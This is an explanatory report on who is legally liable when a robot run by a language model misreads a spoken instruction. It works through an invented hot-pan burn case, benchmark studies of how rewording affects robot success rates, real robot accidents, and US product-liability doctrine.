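# Who is liable when a robot controlled by a language model misreads an instruction and causes harm

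## How a robot acts on spoken instructions, and who supplies it

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. In recent years engineers have connected such models to robots, so that a person can say what should happen in a kitchen or a warehouse and the robot works out the movements, with no programming by the user. This makes a new kind of accident possible, in which the microphone picks up every word and every motor works, but the robot misreads the instruction. A misreading occurs when the robot does something other than what a reasonable listener would take the instruction to mean.

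When a robot misreads an instruction and injures someone, the company that trained the model, the company that built it into the robot, or the person who gave the instruction could be liable. In the United States, liability depends mostly on tort law, the rules that require one party to compensate another for a wrongful injury. These rules vary by state, and those of the European Union and Britain differ on some points. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association of insurance-claims professionals, finds no coherent American regulatory framework for household humanoids. Courts will therefore have to apply general rules that judges developed for other products.

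### From words to movement

Two designs are common. In the first, a language model plans the task and other software moves the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, works this way (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Before the robot runs, its engineers give the model a list of "tools", which are ready-made skills that control the motors to do things such as drive to a place or move the arm. At run time, the model receives the user's words and live video, and produces a plan and tool calls as text. For the instruction "put the pan on the back burner", such a system might call one skill to drive to the stove, another to grasp the handle, and a third to set the pan down at a chosen point.

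Meanwhile, the model follows the video to judge whether a step has finished. In Google's tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from barely begun to nearly complete, and chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It scored 91.3% at identifying the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A planner can also write a short program when no ready-made skill fits. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* describes an earlier model in the same family that located the objects in front of it, predicted the path and grip needed to move them, and then generated code for the action.

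In the second design, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a separate plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model), lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints as inputs, and "robot actions as numerical values" as outputs. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains how one program can do this. A chatbot breaks text into small units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. A vision-language-action model does the same with a sequence that mixes text and image tokens, and the tokens it predicts stand for small movements, such as a slight turn of the wrist or a closing of the fingers. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

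The two designs leave accident investigators different evidence. If a planner's log contains a mistaken step such as "place pan on bench", the error clearly arose before the robot moved. A vision-language-action model may leave only images and columns of numbers. Some of these models now write out their reasoning in words before they act. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents this as a gain in transparency, but the words are not guaranteed to match the process that produced the movement.

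In practice, companies combine the designs. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that ER 2 can pass its plan to a vision-language-action model, which translates each step into low-level commands for the robot. The planner need not be a robotics product. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) says that general-purpose models have become remarkably good at running robots, so a company may find its model controlling a robot that it never specifically trained the model to run.

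### Where the safety layer sits

Engineers can put a safety layer between the model's output and the motors to limit the robot's movements whatever the model outputs. This layer may cap the arm's force or keep the arm out of a certain zone. In the On-Device 2 model card, Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for avoiding collisions and limiting force, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The company supplies the model, but whoever builds the robot has to supply these controllers and mechanisms.

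Cautious behaviour trained into the model is a separate safeguard. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model can also refuse an unsafe tool call and ask for human help when it is unsure. These functions surely prevent some accidents, but they depend on the same model whose errors they are meant to catch. Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

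A true safety layer does not depend on the model, but it is crude. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A force limit permits both. To block only the second, the layer would need information about heat or people, and an engineer would have had to foresee the hazard and pay for a sensor.

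### Who controls what, and who can know what

The model developer, the company that trains the language or vision-language-action model, controls the training data, the testing before release and the terms of supply. It generally knows that misreadings happen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for an earlier version of the on-device model, lists "misalignment with user instruction" among the known risks. But the developer usually cannot know which robot will use the model or what will be on the stove. Other companies use ER 2 over an online connection, and the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid safety-critical uses. These include healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read broadly, this ban covers many kitchens. Google DeepMind also tells prospective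 testers that it has not tried its models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using them safely.

The integrator combines the model with a robot body, sensors and safety functions and sells or installs the result. It knows the arm's reach and lifting capacity, writes the manual, and can test household tasks in a mock kitchen before the first sale. It can test the model but often cannot inspect it. Sometimes it also trains the model further, which helps shape the robot's behaviour. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on two robots that were included only in this later stage of training. Success rates were 53.3% on one and 75.6% on the other, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. The integrator may also be the model's developer, which leaves an injured person with one fewer potential defendant.

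The user, meaning the person or business that runs the robot and gives it instructions, knows the most about the scene. Only the user knows, for example, that a pan has just come off the heat or that a friend is bringing a toddler at four. The user chooses the words and can often change the settings, but has little idea which wordings the model handles badly. An injured bystander has no control over the robot and has not seen a manual or accepted any terms of service.

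Some household robots also rely on human operators. Stewart writes that 1X Technologies' NEO does roughly 60 to 70% of its work autonomously, and a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest. If such a robot injured someone at home, the family would first have to find out whether a model or an employee was controlling it at the time.

The rest of this report uses three legal terms. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness, though for products it usually still requires a defect. A product defect is a flaw that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and it may be in the design, the manufacture of a particular unit, or the lack of an adequate warning.

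### The pan case

There is no decided case to work from, so this report uses an invented one. A household robot, built by one company around another company's model, is helping its owner cook. The owner gives an instruction about a hot pan. The robot picks the pan up, carries it to a low bench and sets it down gently. A visiting child touches the pan and suffers a serious burn. The robot's sensors and motors all worked. The loss is $400,000, which includes treatment and everything else for which a court would award money.

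In version A, the owner told the robot to "put the pan on the back burner", and it put the pan on a bench instead. No reasonable listener would take those words to mean a bench, so the robot clearly misread the instruction, and the owner did nothing unusual.

In version B the owner said "put the pan out of the way". The bench was out of the cook's way, so the words allowed the robot to put the pan there. But most adults would have understood, without being told, that a hot pan should not go where a small child can reach it. Whether the robot misread the instruction is therefore open to dispute. The companies can argue that the owner should have been clearer. The family can answer that people routinely talk this way, and that the companies sold the robot as able to understand ordinary speech.

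In version C, the robot came with a safety function, absent in versions A and B, that prevents the arm from setting down hot objects below counter height. The owner found it a nuisance and switched it off, despite an on-screen warning that burns could result. The instruction was the same plain one as in version A, and the model made the same error. The safety function was the only part of the robot that would have made that error harmless.

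The robot did not strike anyone or move too fast in any of the versions, so an ordinary force limit would not have prevented any of the three accidents.

### How far such robots are in use

Most robots in use in late 2026 could not misread a spoken instruction, because they are single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spraying car bodies. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Humanoids are the most visible of the newer kinds of robot. About 2,500 shipped in 2024. *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) gives roughly 16,000 installations for 2025, and one projection for 2026 is around 82,000. These figures come from different counts, but they suggest a total of roughly 100,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, not all of which take spoken instructions.

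Factories have gone furthest in using these robots. Google DeepMind released its latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable. Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that humanoids running the model in a trial on a Mercedes-Benz line succeeded 96% of the time at gathering car parts into kits and sorting mixed metal brackets. In September, Agility Robotics presented a humanoid for work close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes as a milestone for the industry.

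Home use is at an earlier stage, but customers can already buy robots for their homes. Stewart lists NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Unitree's small R1 at $4,900. In late 2025, Figure AI began home tests of its third humanoid, which responds to natural-language commands.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless fumbles, and only some would be misreadings. Researchers have begun to measure the frequency of misreadings separately.

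### Accidents and claims so far

The best-known recent accident happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China, where a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* gathers the original Chinese reports. The boy's mother posted a video and said he was not seriously hurt. There were no clear barriers between the robot and the children, and nobody has established the exact cause. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 70 pounds (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

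The robot that kicked a boy during a show probably did not misread an instruction. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that shows of this kind run pre-programmed moves and that the boy leaned in during a spinning kick. Lim adds that a G1 had already injured a child in March, when it swung its arm during a dance routine at a festival. On those facts, a claim would depend on barriers and sensors, not on how the robot interpreted language. Nisevic and Ge write that the operator, the manufacturer and the software developers could be liable, but they think it more pressing to ask why the robot was capable of hurting a child.

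A closer case is an accident in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026, when a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Unlike the pan robot, which misreads a sentence, this robot misread a scene, but here too the hardware apparently worked and the interpretation failed. The transport company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship, which held the robot's telemetry, replied that the data put the robot at the roadside for several minutes.

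Starship also faces a lawsuit in Arizona. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant who was 73 at the time, alleges that one of its robots crossed in front of her in a university garage in 2023, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that police recorded a cut on her arm and doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. She argues that the company failed to operate the robot safely, which is in substance a negligence claim. A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires each delivery robot to have a remote human monitor and at least $100,000 of insurance. That sum would cover a quarter of the loss in the pan case. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a cyclist in New Jersey says he plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly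 struck him.

As of early December 2026, public reporting showed no court decision about an injury caused by a robot under a language model's control. Stewart expects the first serious lawsuit over a home-robot injury to resemble the early litigation over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, with long fights over proprietary data and a manufacturer arguing that the user misused the product or failed to supervise it.

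## How robots misread instructions, and how often

In a lawsuit over the pan case, the parties would first have to work out which of four failures led the robot to put the pan on the bench. The robot may understand "burner" but not "hob". It may do what it usually does with pans in that kitchen, whatever the owner says. It may guess badly at a vague request, such as "out of the way" in version B. Or it may try to put the pan on the burner but fumble it onto the bench. A fumble is not a misreading, because the robot was attempting the right task, and the evidence for it would come from the motors, grippers and depth cameras.

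In 2026 several research groups measured these failures separately. Most of them used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, bottles and groceries or turns on a stove. Vision-language-action models often succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO runs, but Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) warned in *LIBERO-Plus* that such scores may hide basic weaknesses. Language problems are especially easy to miss because the standard test uses the same sentences as the training data.

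### The same request in different words

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewording alone. It uses ten tasks that start from an identical scene, so only the instruction shows which task the user wants. It includes 4,092 rewordings that keep the meaning of the original instructions. For example, "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cooktop", "could you turn on the stove?" or "the stove is still off". With the reworded instructions, success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points across seven model versions.

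In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released systems on the same reworded instructions, three times each. The gap between the best and worst systems was at most 1.6 points with standard wording and 31 points with reworded instructions.

| Model | Kim and colleagues: standard wording | Reworded | Wang and colleagues: standard wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
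| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | – | – | 97.9% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | – | – | 97.9% | 74.3% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 96.5% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | – | – | 97.6% | 70.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% | – | – |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | – | – |
| FastWAM | – | – | 96.6% | 51.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | – | – |

The table leaves out second versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. For the two models in both studies, scores on reworded instructions differ by less than half a point between studies, which is good evidence that the measurement is sound. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, a related type that also learns to predict how a scene will change. Wang and colleagues consider only their figures for π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM fully comparable, and treat the rest as provisional.

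Changes to object names caused most of the problems. When Kim and colleagues replaced an object's name with a common synonym, success was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower than when they kept the name. They suspect the cause is the training data, in which each object often has only one name. Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% when the wording of the action stayed the same to about 48% when the user asked a question or hinted.

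Small changes in wording sometimes decide whether a robot carries out an instruction. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5, a widely studied model from the company Physical Intelligence, turned on a simulated stove in 50 out of 50 scenes when told to "switch on the stove", but in only one when told to "switch on the hot plate". The most ordinary wording isn't always the most reliable. For one task, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" only 6% of the time. With an earlier model, π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 and expected about 21 of them to differ significantly by chance, so some of the smaller gaps may not be real, though chance does not explain the fall from 50 successes to one.

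The results above all come from simulation, but Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tested a real arm running π0.5. They tried 15 wordings of one task, with the apple and the pan always in the same place, and the robot completed the task with six of them. "Put the red apple in the pan" worked, as did "apple on pan" and a sentence that began with "grab" instead of "put". A similar sentence that began with "take" failed, as did a version with typing errors. Two of the nine failed wordings never mentioned the pan, so those failures are hardly the robot's fault. The paper does not state how many times each wording was tried, so the experiment shows that the problem exists on real hardware but does not give a reliable rate.

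The owner in the pan case could not have predicted this, because a user cannot tell from the words "hot plate" that the robot will fail.

### A changed word that changes nothing

A robot scores well on rewording tests if it does the same thing when the words change, but sometimes a new word changes the task and the robot should do something different.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested real robots in six scenes. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach, much as a user might ask for the milk instead of the ketchup. The model π0.5 completed the task with the newly named object in 5.8% of trials and with the original object in 74.2%. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. In simulation, four models completed the requested task in 0% to 11.5% of trials.

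This is probably because many training sets pair each scene with a single task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on camera images without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes 21,350 simulated runs with OpenVLA-OFT. On a set of grocery tasks, the model succeeded 97 to 100% of the time even when the instruction was gibberish or blank. With gibberish or blank instructions in scenes that allowed several tasks, it completed the right one in only 10 to 13% of runs. π0.5 depends more on the words but shows the same pattern. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), it succeeded without an instruction in 31.6% of runs on the grocery tasks and 5.8% on the tasks that share a scene.

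This failure fits version A of the pan case well. If the robot's training demonstrations always ended with a pan on a bench, the robot might put the pan there whatever the owner said. The movement would be smooth, and the log would contain the owner's exact words.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 were comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing and to the names of objects that were not in the scene, but very sensitive to words for direction. The results on rewording seem more reassuring than those of Kim and colleagues, but Wulff traced the effect of wording through the models' internal calculations, while Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks. A model may also be insensitive to rewording because it makes little use of the words. The sensitivity to direction matters here because "back" tells the robot which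 burner to use.

Language models that only choose from a list of actions, as a planner does, seem to have a milder form of the problem. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) tested four text-only models on 85 situations recorded from a real robot, each with a list of possible actions. No robot moved during the test. The strongest model, GLM-5, kept the correct action in 96.1% of cases when only the wording changed, and switched correctly in 84.3% when the meaning changed. The weakest scored 65.7% and 47.1%. All four were better at keeping a correct action than at switching when the meaning changed.

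### Vague requests

In version B, the owner's instruction is ambiguous. It might be sensible to ask what the owner meant, but models do not reliably ask. When Chen and colleagues told π0.5 to "put the apple away", the arm moved at random and did not head for the apple. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models, without guidance, tend to overestimate how well they understand a vague command. The system in that study asks targeted questions first, and its results matched users' intentions more closely. Its developers have not yet extended it to robots working in real surroundings.

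The hard part is deciding when the robot should ask the user for clarification. *CLUE* (2026) describes a detector that looks at which parts of the camera image the model connects with the instruction. If the model connects it with several objects, such as three apples, the detector flags the instruction as ambiguous. *Take That for Me* (2025) has the robot try to identify the object first and ask only if that fails. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot first moves to get a better view, so it doesn't ask the user questions it could answer by looking.

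These methods mostly settle which object the user means. That would not help much in version B, where there is only one pan and the doubt is about where to put it. A detector that looks for several matching objects would probably not trigger a question. The robot could usefully ask whether a low bench is acceptable for a hot pan while a child is visiting, but it would first have to recognize that the ambiguous destination could be dangerous. Questions also take up the user's time, and an owner who gets too many may switch them off, as the owner in version C switched off the safety function.

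### A correct reading carried out badly

Kim and colleagues also developed a way to separate misread instructions from errors of execution. For each task, they calculated the arm's average path in successful runs and measured how far each failed run strayed from it. They counted a failed run as a failure to identify the task if it strayed further than any successful run, and as an error of execution otherwise. Failures to identify the task made up between 79.5% and 95.5% of all failures, depending on the model.

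So in this test most failures began with the instruction. The method is imperfect, because an arm that wanders aimlessly also strays from the path without carrying out any definite wrong task. The share of failures that begin with the instruction would be lower where objects are harder to handle. In the real-arm trials by Chen and colleagues, the main weakness of their own system was its grip, and faulty depth estimates sometimes made it release an object too high above the surface. If a pan were dropped this way, the relevant questions would concern the gripper and the depth camera, not the wording of the instruction.

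An accident investigator could use the same method if the robot had stored its joint positions. In the pan case, if the arm moved straight to the bench and set the pan down gently, that would suggest the robot had misread the instruction.

### Where the instruction gets lost

Experiments suggest that a robot can pick up the wrong object even when information about the right one is still present in its model. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the object named in the instruction from the model's internal numbers. The probes were almost always right, even though the robots usually went for a different object. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose a movement.

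In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran the VLA-Adapter model twice in the same scene, once with the standard instruction and once with a rewording. In the reworded run, they replaced the language information with that from the standard run just before the last stage of the part that produces actions. This change alone raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

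Yin and Zhang found that rewording an instruction usually preserved the task. They compared the movement VLA-Adapter predicted with the movements for ten tasks, and it was closest to the correct one in 67.5% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. They concluded that rewording slightly shifts the model's internal representation and that the part that produces actions cannot handle the shift. When they estimated the typical shift and removed it, the success rate in 20 further runs rose from 55% to 90%.

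This does not explain every model. In π0.5, no single swap removed more than 31.3% of the difference between the two predicted movements, and in a small model called SmolVLA the maximum was 10.5%. The information seems to be spread over many stages in these models. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the failures they measured.

They also found that π0.5 initially grouped instructions internally by the object they named, but after further training on particular scenes, the middle stages of the model grouped them mainly by scene. This bears on who is responsible, because integrators often do this kind of training and could weaken a model's use of language without noticing, particularly if they test the robot only with the sentences they used in training.

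### What reduces misreadings

The simplest remedy is to train the model on many wordings of each instruction, but this only partly solves the problem. The π0 model that Watts and Cui studied had already been trained this way. They estimated a relative benefit of about 20% for naturally phrased requests, but changing one word could still move the model's success rate by as much as 61 percentage points.

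Watts and Cui changed the instruction rather than the model. They collected success scores or estimates for 5,453 combinations of task and phrase, and a language model turned the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before the robot moves, another language model rewrites the user's instruction once according to these rules. On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, π0's success rate rose by 16 to 27% in relative terms, but it started at only about 25%, so the robot still failed in roughly 70% of runs. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks included in its training and did not improve on others.

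Rewriting needs no retraining, but its two model calls add about 4 seconds with a small local model and up to about 20 seconds with a large online one. A user may accept that delay when a robot is tidying a shelf, but less readily when a pot is boiling over. Rewriting also cannot supply what the user left out. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related method that combines several rewrites of the same instruction. The method made robots perform more consistently when sentence structure varied, but it was not enough when key words were missing.

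Rebuilding part of the model takes more work. Yin and Zhang added a separate language program that processes the instruction without the camera image, and retrained the action part from scratch. Success on the reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. π0.5, which started much higher, rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%. Its success with standard wording first fell from 93% to 91%, then reached 96% after twice the training. In a small trial on a real robot with six tasks, the original VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The rebuilt version succeeded 50% of the time with standard wording and 40% with new wording, which is still too unreliable for tasks where a mistake could hurt someone.

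Using a planner may help more. Chen and colleagues built ARCHITECT, a planner in which a general-purpose language model writes a program for the robot. It completed the apple task with 13 of the 15 wordings, compared with six for π0.5. But it needs more human effort. In the main trials, an expert could correct it during up to five practice attempts before scoring began.

### What the tests can prove in court

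The dates of these studies may help an injured person show that the problem was already known. Fei and colleagues first circulated their warning in 2025, and Kim and colleagues published their results in March 2026. Google DeepMind's model card also lists misalignment with user instructions as a known risk. A company that sells a household robot in late 2026 can hardly argue that nobody knew about the problem. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could measure it, since the rewording test is public and two teams obtained nearly the same results with it. The remedies show that companies can prevent some of these failures, but whether any remedy counts as a reasonable alternative design, and whether a firm must run such tests at all, are separate legal questions.

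The studies cannot show how often robots injure people at home. Wang and colleagues say that their scores leave out the severity of collisions and the presence of people nearby, and they warn against treating the scores as safety certification. None of the experiments described above scored physical danger alongside task failure, so a robot arm that freezes and one that puts a hot pan beside a child both count as one failed run. The failure rates also don't carry over directly to a kitchen. π0.5 failed on about 29% of the reworded instructions, but the researchers chose those wordings to cover many types of variation, and a family may use a few of them daily and the rest never.

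Scores also depend on the test. The six systems that Wang and colleagues examined averaged 84.3% on the changed instructions in Fei and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 70.9% on Kim and colleagues' rewordings. Cosmos Policy ranked second on one test and fifth on the other. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could honestly cite the figure that better supported their case. The robot involved may also run a model that neither benchmark covered. Wang and colleagues left out models available only through a company's closed online service, which excludes planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2.

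The family could better show what caused a particular accident by testing the robot itself. Their expert could rebuild the kitchen, with a cold pan and no child, and give the same instruction 50 times, then change one word and repeat the test. If the robot put the pan on the bench for "back burner" but on the stove for "rear burner", the wording was the problem. If it put the pan on the bench whatever the expert said, it was not acting on the words. The test would need the software version running on the day of the accident, which the company may since have replaced.

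## Strict liability for malfunctions and the consumer expectations test

Suppose the family's expert repeats the instruction fifty times in the rebuilt kitchen and shows that the robot misread it. The court would then know what happened, but not who must pay. The family would rather rely on strict liability than prove carelessness, because the companies would hold most of the evidence of carelessness. Strict liability requires that the thing that failed be a product and have a defect, and the companies could contest both points in the pan case.

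### Is a model a product?

The robot itself is clearly a product. A company makes it in quantity and sells it with the model included, so the integrator has little to gain from arguing otherwise. The model developer has more to gain from arguing that it sells a service, particularly if robots access the model online, as they do with Gemini Robotics ER 2.

American courts have long kept services out of strict liability. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) lists physicians, accountants, engineers and architects among the exempt professionals. They sell their judgment and are liable only when they use it carelessly. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people fell seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat, and a federal appeals court rejected their product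 claims against the publisher. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart directly, as a tool. A robot planner's output looks more like the chart. Although it is text, the robot carries it out, and nobody reads it for its ideas.

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, above all whether mass production exposes many people to the same danger. Some older cases are consistent with this approach. One federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because the publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to anyone, while a court in Hawaii refused to apply strict liability to scuba lessons. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body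 of judges, lawyers and professors, similarly treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Restatements aren't binding, but courts often adopt them. On this approach, a model that runs unchanged on thousands of household robots is a product, but one that a developer retrained for a single customer's warehouse might not be.

Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites a California state court that held in 2023 that they are not. According to Sharkey, the court reasoned that users of the same algorithm have different experiences, whereas product liability assumes a static thing. A federal court in California considered the platforms' features one by one and accepted several as products. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could use the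 state court's reasoning, but it might not gain much, because the state court let the negligence claims go ahead, and in March 2026 a jury found social media companies negligent.

The first major ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to chatbots on the Character A.I. app. The court held that the app was a product where her claims arose from defects in it, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The court declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would have protected.

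The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model underlying the app and had played a substantial part in integrating that model into the app. The court would not have treated Google as a component supplier if she had alleged only that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public. This part of the ruling matters most to a company that supplies a model for someone else's robot. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Google had not made the app "or any component part of it".

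Nobody proved these allegations. The court ruled on them at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when it had to take the plaintiff's version of the facts as true, and the parties later settled. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The trial court's ruling on the motion to dismiss does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites that ruling as holding that such chatbots are products, which is somewhat broader than its wording, but he still considers the status of AI models unsettled. He also notes that a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is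 a product.

The distinction in *Garcia* helps the family in the pan case, because a hot pan injured the child, rather than any idea or expression. It should not matter that the child was a visitor, because Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. By then, every other state that had considered the question had done the same.

Legislators could settle whether AI models are products. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety organization, drafted a model state law that would declare the most advanced AI models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. If an integrator retrains a model for its own robot, that might count as a substantial alteration. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a bipartisan US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify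 AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. The European Union already includes software in its definition of a product.

A model that counts as a product can still fall outside strict liability. As Ramakrishnan points out, product liability covers only things that a business sells or distributes commercially. If a developer with no commercial motive publishes its model for anyone to download, an injured person would probably have to show that the developer was negligent. A family hurt by a robot built around such a model might have a strict liability claim only against the integrator.

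### Manufacturing defect or design defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when one unit departs from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. Manufacturing defects are the easiest to prove. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the Third Restatement does not require the injured person to show that the departure made the product unreasonably dangerous. With a design defect, every unit matches the intended design, but that design is itself defective, so the court has to decide how safe it should have been.

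On the usual understanding, a misreading by a correctly installed model points to a design defect. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and every robot with the same software version holds the same file. If the owner's copy is intact, the robot matches its design, and any other unit would tend to make the same mistake. A file corrupted during download or a camera mounted crookedly by a worker would instead point to a manufacturing defect. The family's expert could test this by putting a second robot of the same make in the rebuilt kitchen. If it also carried the pan to the bench, the fault would probably lie in the design.

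The family could still argue for the easier category, manufacturing defect. No company intended its robot to respond to "put the pan on the back burner" by putting the pan on a bench. If "intended design" includes what the maker meant the robot to do, every misreading departs from that design and is therefore a manufacturing defect.

This argument has some force because nobody designs a model's weights as an engineer designs a hinge. Ramakrishnan describes training as an automated process of trial and error, in which the weights are "discovered rather than designed". He worries that a jury told to look for a better design will be confused when the real complaint is that the company tested too little. Still, people make design choices around the weights. They choose the training scenes and decide whether the robot should ask about vague requests and whether to fit a heat sensor. An integrator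 also decides whether to train the model further on its own scenes. Most courts would probably find these choices sufficient to treat a misreading as a design question.

### Section 402A and the malfunction doctrine

An older rule may spare the family from having to choose a category. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, the 1965 rule from which most American product liability law grew, makes a seller liable for harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all reasonable care. According to Sharkey, courts justified such a rule on the grounds that the manufacturer is better placed to test the product and track its failures, that it can spread the cost through insurance or a higher price, and that an injured customer can rarely prove what went wrong in the factory. Proof is even harder for a family trying to find an error among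 billions of weights.

Section 402A did not divide defects into types. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, argues that the section's drafters judged a product by its performance. His example is a gun that fires in its owner's hand when the owner has not touched the trigger. We can conclude that the gun is defective without knowing whether the fault lay in its manufacture or its design.

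Courts still apply this idea as the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, a court may infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident. According to Ramakrishnan, evidence of a clear malfunction is enough in many states to send the question of defect to a jury. The company can then offer its own explanation, which the jury may accept.

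Version A fits this doctrine fairly well. The instruction was clear, the robot did something else, and the plaintiff can use the log to show that the microphone picked up every word. The company's best argument is that such models misread a certain share of instructions even when working normally, so a single misreading does not suggest that something went wrong. This argument is risky because the company comes close to admitting that every robot it sold has the same weakness.

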